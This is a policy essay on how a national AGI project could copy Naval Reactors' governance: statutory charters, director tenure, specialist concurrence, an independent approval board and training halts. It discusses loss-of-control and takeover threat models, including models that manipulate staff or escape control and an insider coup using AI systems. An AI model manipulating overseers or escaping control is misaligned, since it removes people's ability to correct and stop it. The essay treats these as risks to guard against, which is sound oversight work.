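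Joint authority would give the project's director posts in two departments. If one department refused money or computers, the director could ask the other. This worked for Rickover because he needed both the reactors, which the Atomic Energy Commission controlled, and the Navy's ships. A second title in a department with no staff, money or interest in the project would achieve very little. The Department of Energy is an obvious first home because it runs the national laboratories. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, might make a better second home than the Pentagon because it would have less reason to hurry.

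Congress could also copy the rule that only two secretaries acting together can remove the director. The rule protects the director only if at least one secretary is willing to refuse the president, and the president chooses both. It would probably delay a dismissal and make it more public, but not prevent it.

The eight-year term fits AI less well. A director who started one in December 2018 would have taken office before OpenAI announced GPT-2 and would only now be leaving. A five-year term might be better, because it would still always include a presidential election and would let the project sooner replace a director whose knowledge was out of date.

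An AGI charter could easily require a technically qualified director, but finding the right one would be harder. The naval charter requires experience in naval nuclear propulsion, which plenty of people had by 1982, whereas nobody has run a state AGI project. The nearest candidates work for AI companies, and many own shares whose value depends on fast progress. AI experts also disagree about the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. The Navy's requirement favors cautious people mainly because every qualified candidate has spent years in a cautious organization. A similar requirement in an AGI charter would not have that effect for a long time.

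Direct access would let the director take a problem to either secretary and question any engineer or contractor without going through managers. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a faster channel for emergencies, modeled on CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AGI project could set up both kinds of access immediately, but they would help only if the director read the messages and acted on them.

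The director could also be responsible for a model from the choice of training data to the deletion of the weights. The people who trained a model then couldn't hand it to the Pentagon and leave others to find its faults. But the director would need control over every copy. If a company kept one for its customers, or an intelligence agency ran its own version, the director would be responsible for a model that he or she couldn't switch off. Congress could give the director that control over models the government trains on its own computers, but not over those the companies already have.

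Contracts without speed bonuses would be the hardest feature to copy. The government could offer an AI company the same fixed fee that Naval Reactors pays the operator of its laboratories, Bettis and Knolls. But those laboratories do no other work, whereas an AI company could use what it learned to improve its own products, and its employees would own shares that rose if it reached AGI first. A fixed fee wouldn't remove those incentives, so the project would need contractors with no AI business of their own, which rules out all the leading companies.

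### What would have to grow

The director of Naval Reactors has a say in who operates a reactor. An AGI project's director could have a similar say in who may start a training run, copy the weights or give a model new permissions. This power should cover AI systems as well as people, because the project would soon use its own models to do research.

A school would take much longer to set up. The Navy can spend six months teaching reactor physics because the physics doesn't change. Nobody has an equivalent course on controlling AI models more capable than their operators, and much of the material would be out of date before the first students had finished. NASA found in 2003 that one of the naval laboratories was planning to film lectures by its senior experts before they retired, but an AGI project would have no such experts.

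The project could adopt concurrence on its first day for slow, expensive decisions such as starting a large training run. Specialists in security, testing and the internal workings of models would each have to agree in writing. This would be impractical for the small changes engineers make every day, so someone would have to decide which changes needed agreement, and a dangerous one could be mistaken for routine. The project could also copy the Navy's "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for technical decisions. These would be especially useful in AI, where people often change employers.

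Concurrence works only if people are prepared to refuse. Engineers learn whether refusing is safe by watching what happens to the first few colleagues who do it, and a charter can do little to speed up this learning.

Several recent works on AI borrow from research on high-reliability organizations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends habits such as preoccupation with failure and reluctance to simplify. A research team could easily write these into its rules, but they would be tested when a researcher's discovery delayed an important launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safety cultures as developing through five stages: pathological (marked by blame and denial), reactive, bureaucratic, proactive and generative. It recommends that auditors check whether people actively look for hidden faults, since a company can have good policies without doing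 so.

Documents alone are a poor guide to risk culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75 percent for having a strong risk culture, noting that its published framework mentioned "embedding risk-aware practices" in daily work, which any company could write. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) points to a better method from nuclear power: outside experts visit a plant, watch people work, interview the staff and examine past decisions.

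Kroll and colleagues warn managers against treating culture as a component they can install to solve a problem. They argue that culture affects which safety measures people see as possible and legitimate, but doesn't carry out those measures.

The stages don't come with dates, so the best evidence on timing is from older organizations. After Three Mile Island, the power companies took most of a decade to change their habits, even with a regulator and an insurer pushing them. Naval Reactors asks new headquarters engineers to commit to five years, and only then decides which to keep. Five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for a new AGI project. It could take longer if the project began by merging several companies with different habits, or less time if it started small and hired people who already agreed about safety.

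Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some experts expect AGI before 2030. If they're right, a state AGI project would do its most dangerous work before it had a mature safety culture, so it would need formal checks more than the Navy does.

| Feature | Use in an AGI project | What it needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter fixed in statute | Stops a president from changing the rules alone | Lasting support in Congress | At once |
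| Joint authority | Gives the director a second source of help | Two departments with a real stake | At once |
| Removal only by two secretaries | Delays a dismissal and makes it public | A secretary willing to refuse | At once |
| Eight-year term | Keeps the director past an election | Knowledge that stays current | At once, but shorter |
| Technically qualified director | Lets the director judge the staff's work | Candidates who don't profit from speed | Rule at once, candidates over years |
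| Direct access | Gets bad news past managers | A director who acts on it | At once |
| Whole-life responsibility | Makes one person answerable from training to deletion | Control of every copy | At once, for government models only |
| Control over selection and training | Keeps unsuitable people and AI systems away from the controls | A school and a stable body of knowledge | Veto at once, school over years |
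| Concurrence | Lets specialists hold up a bad decision | Staff who are prepared to refuse | Rule at once, habit over years |
| Contracts without speed bonuses | Removes a reward for rushing | Contractors with no AI business of their own | Not with today's leading companies |

### Should the project regulate itself?

The Navy regulates its own reactors to keep one person responsible and because few outsiders know enough to judge them. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program can also point to its record. In a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it attributed that record to its "strong, centralized oversight" and its commitment to criticizing itself.

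But the program has had some outside review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review of "Section 91.b." Reactors* (1966) explains that the committee, a body of experts, examined military reactors with the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff under a 1961 presidential directive. NRC's *ACRS Review Under Atomic Energy Act* still lists naval reactors among the subjects that the NRC can refer to the committee, which can criticize a naval design but can't forbid it.

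An AGI project would start without a safety record or a settled science, and its leaders would be under great pressure to succeed. In these ways it would resemble the early civilian nuclear program more than today's Navy. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes the licensing of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit where some fuel later melted. A group of power companies applied to build it in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee warned that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. The Commission kept the warning from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The Commission's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the Commission then issued a conditional permit.

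In the late 1950s, congressional staff considered separating the Commission's safety work from its promotion of nuclear power, and the Commission studied the idea itself in 1961. Both decided it was too early because the industry was so young, and Congress did not make the change until 1974. People will probably also argue that AI is too young for a separate regulator. That argument has some merit, since a young field has few experts to spare for a regulator, but people also know least about what can go wrong when a field is young.

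### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes far more independent control over a state AGI project than the Navy accepts, without arguing for or against such a project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse the project's main decisions. The project would pause before training a large model, after the main training, and before using the model internally or giving it new permissions. Each time, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

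An audit team, perhaps with its own inspector general, would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. At each stop, a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. That team would have no say over whether to continue, because people who have to choose between safety and speed may adjust their estimates to suit the choice. A third office would track China's progress, since the people building AGI would have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

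The proposal also changes how dissent works. At Naval Reactors, the director rules on an engineer's objection. Hastings-Woodhouse would send the objection to a panel from outside the engineer's chain of command, as the NRC does, and let a representative argue it so that the engineer could stay anonymous.

Any technical employee could also halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. The employee would go to one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had become good at manipulating people. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior officials. A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a halt but not order one. This would reduce the risk of sabotage but might be too slow in an emergency.

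Finally, the project would decide in advance which model abilities were intolerable, such as guiding an amateur through making and releasing a biological weapon. If a model reached one of these abilities, work on it would stop until the project had effective safeguards. A single national project could enforce the same limits on all its teams, whereas a private company may lower its standards to keep up with a less careful competitor.

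As an illustration of a numerical limit, Wasil and colleagues suggest a 1 in 100,000 chance of AI systems escaping human control, without specifying a time period. Nobody could demonstrate such a low risk from experience. By the 3/N rule, it would take about 300,000 trials without an escape, and the first escape might be irreversible. The project would have to rely on understanding how its models work, which no one yet does in enough detail.

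Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that had created the project to win a race might find a pause hard to accept.

The Navy would mainly object that such a board blurs responsibility, and McKee refused even a group of advisers. But the argument about scarce expertise is weaker for AI, because independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research already study dangerous models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from them.

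A bigger difficulty is keeping the board's seats filled. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the nuclear weapons plants, as a partial model for choosing members. It has five seats, and the Senate must confirm each member. GAO (2025) reported that the board had fallen to two members that January, losing its quorum for the second time in two years, and would be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings if it lost one more. It lost another member in October, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) noted that President Trump had nominated nobody to the board since returning to office.

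The weapons plants kept working without a full board, and also during a lapse in funding for fiscal year 2026, when the Department of Energy sent home most of the NNSA's federal staff. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) described this in an April letter that still listed only one member. An AGI law would instead need to stop large training runs whenever the board lacked a quorum or its inspectors lacked funding.

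### A new president and an old limit

Suppose an AGI project lets its models speed up its research to at most three times the pace of the human staff. The number is invented, but Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard limit of this kind because a thirtyfold speed-up could require thirty times as many hours of human review. The director thinks the reviewers are already struggling. A new president believes China is close behind and wants to lift the limit and replace the director.

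In an ordinary office, the director is a political appointee who resigns by Inauguration Day. The limit on how fast the models run is an internal policy, so an acting head can cancel it with a memo that week. Some staff may object, resign or talk to reporters, and Congress may hold a hearing, but the models will already be running faster by then.

Outsiders might not even know that the limit had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reports in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents companies from releasing frontier models. The administration has not specified its criteria, so it could relax them without outsiders noticing.

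A president may want to remove a director who is two years into an eight-year term and hasn't resigned. Under a charter like the Navy's, both secretaries have to agree to a dismissal. Newly appointed secretaries would owe their jobs to the president, but one of them may have promised the Senate to respect the charter. The president could also fire the director without the secretaries, which *Trump v. Slaughter* may or may not allow. The director could sue, but might be out of office in the meantime, as Slaughter was while the Supreme Court considered her case.

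The dismissal would probably take weeks or months and attract a lot of attention. If it succeeded, the charter would then help the president, because the new director would set the standards alone, could lift the limit on the first day, and would have an eight-year term. The president could choose an AGI director from among many capable researchers who think the limit is unnecessary.

The law could also create a five-member board and require four votes to raise the limit. If the new director asked to raise it and three members voted no, the president could fire those three, as *Slaughter* probably allows. The remaining two couldn't produce four votes, so the limit would stay in force. The president would need the Senate to confirm at least two replacements, and the law could forbid acting members. This might take only a few months if the president's party controlled the Senate, but senators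 would have to vote on the replacements knowing why the seats were empty.

The board can hold out like this only if the law forbids the project from going ahead without the board's approval. If the project could go ahead unless the board objected, firing three members would remove the obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies carry out their work, and Congress could still require quorums and supermajorities. The Service also warns that such rules can prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. An AGI project could be delayed for months because nobody had the authority to approve a safe model.

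A president could still order the project to ignore the board. Unlike the memo in the ordinary office, that order would make the engineers choose between the president and the law, and at least some would probably refuse to comply.

### When the director is the danger

In that example the director was careful and the president was in a hurry, but it could easily be the other way around. A director might ignore staff warnings to be first, even after a new president had won election partly by promising to slow down. The charter would then protect a reckless director from an elected government that wanted more safety.

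A power-seeking director would be even more dangerous. An admiral can't do much with the Navy's reactors except allow or forbid their use. The head of an AGI project might control systems that could break into computer networks, influence public opinion or do the work of thousands of loyal officials. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to prepare for an attempted coup by people inside the project, and thinks the response might have to include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Given that risk, it seems unwise to give anyone an eight-year term and make them hard to dismiss.

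The AI safety proposals address concentration of power less thoroughly than loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem for others to study. Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limits allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of AI causing an unprecedented concentration of power, a hundred times the limit for loss of control. The researchers say the numbers aren't a ranking of priorities, but a government that adopted them would treat a takeover by people as much more tolerable than one by machines.

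Congress could make the charter expire after, say, five years unless members voted to renew it. They would then have to examine the director's record instead of letting the arrangement continue out of habit. But opponents of a careful director could end the charter by blocking the vote. It would be better if only the project's permission to train new models expired and its safety limits stayed in force, so that anyone who wanted the work to continue would have to persuade Congress.

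Regular reports to Congress would make it harder for a director to conceal problems. The audit team should send them directly to the committees, in classified form where necessary, because the project's leaders could withhold a damaging report, as the Atomic Energy Commission withheld one on Fermi 1. But reports are useful only if members of Congress are willing to act on them, and many of Rickover's overseers admired him.

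Splitting the director's powers would offer stronger protection. The director, the board and the president could each halt training alone, but restarting it would require approval from both the director and the board. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal already lets the president order an immediate halt and gives the board the final decision on whether to resume.

Congress could apply the same principle to dismissals. Either secretary could suspend the director, but a suspension would also stop large training runs and freeze the safety limits until the board had reviewed the project. This would let an administration act the same day if it feared the director was reckless, but it would gain nothing by suspending a careful director in order to go faster.

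Stopping isn't always safe. A less careful rival might take the lead during a long pause, or the project's models might be protecting computer networks that would be vulnerable without them. Dividing power between a director and a board would also remove part of what made the naval director effective. Rickover could reject a bad component and order the work needed to replace it, but an AGI director who halted a training run would need the board's permission to restart it, even after fixing the problem.
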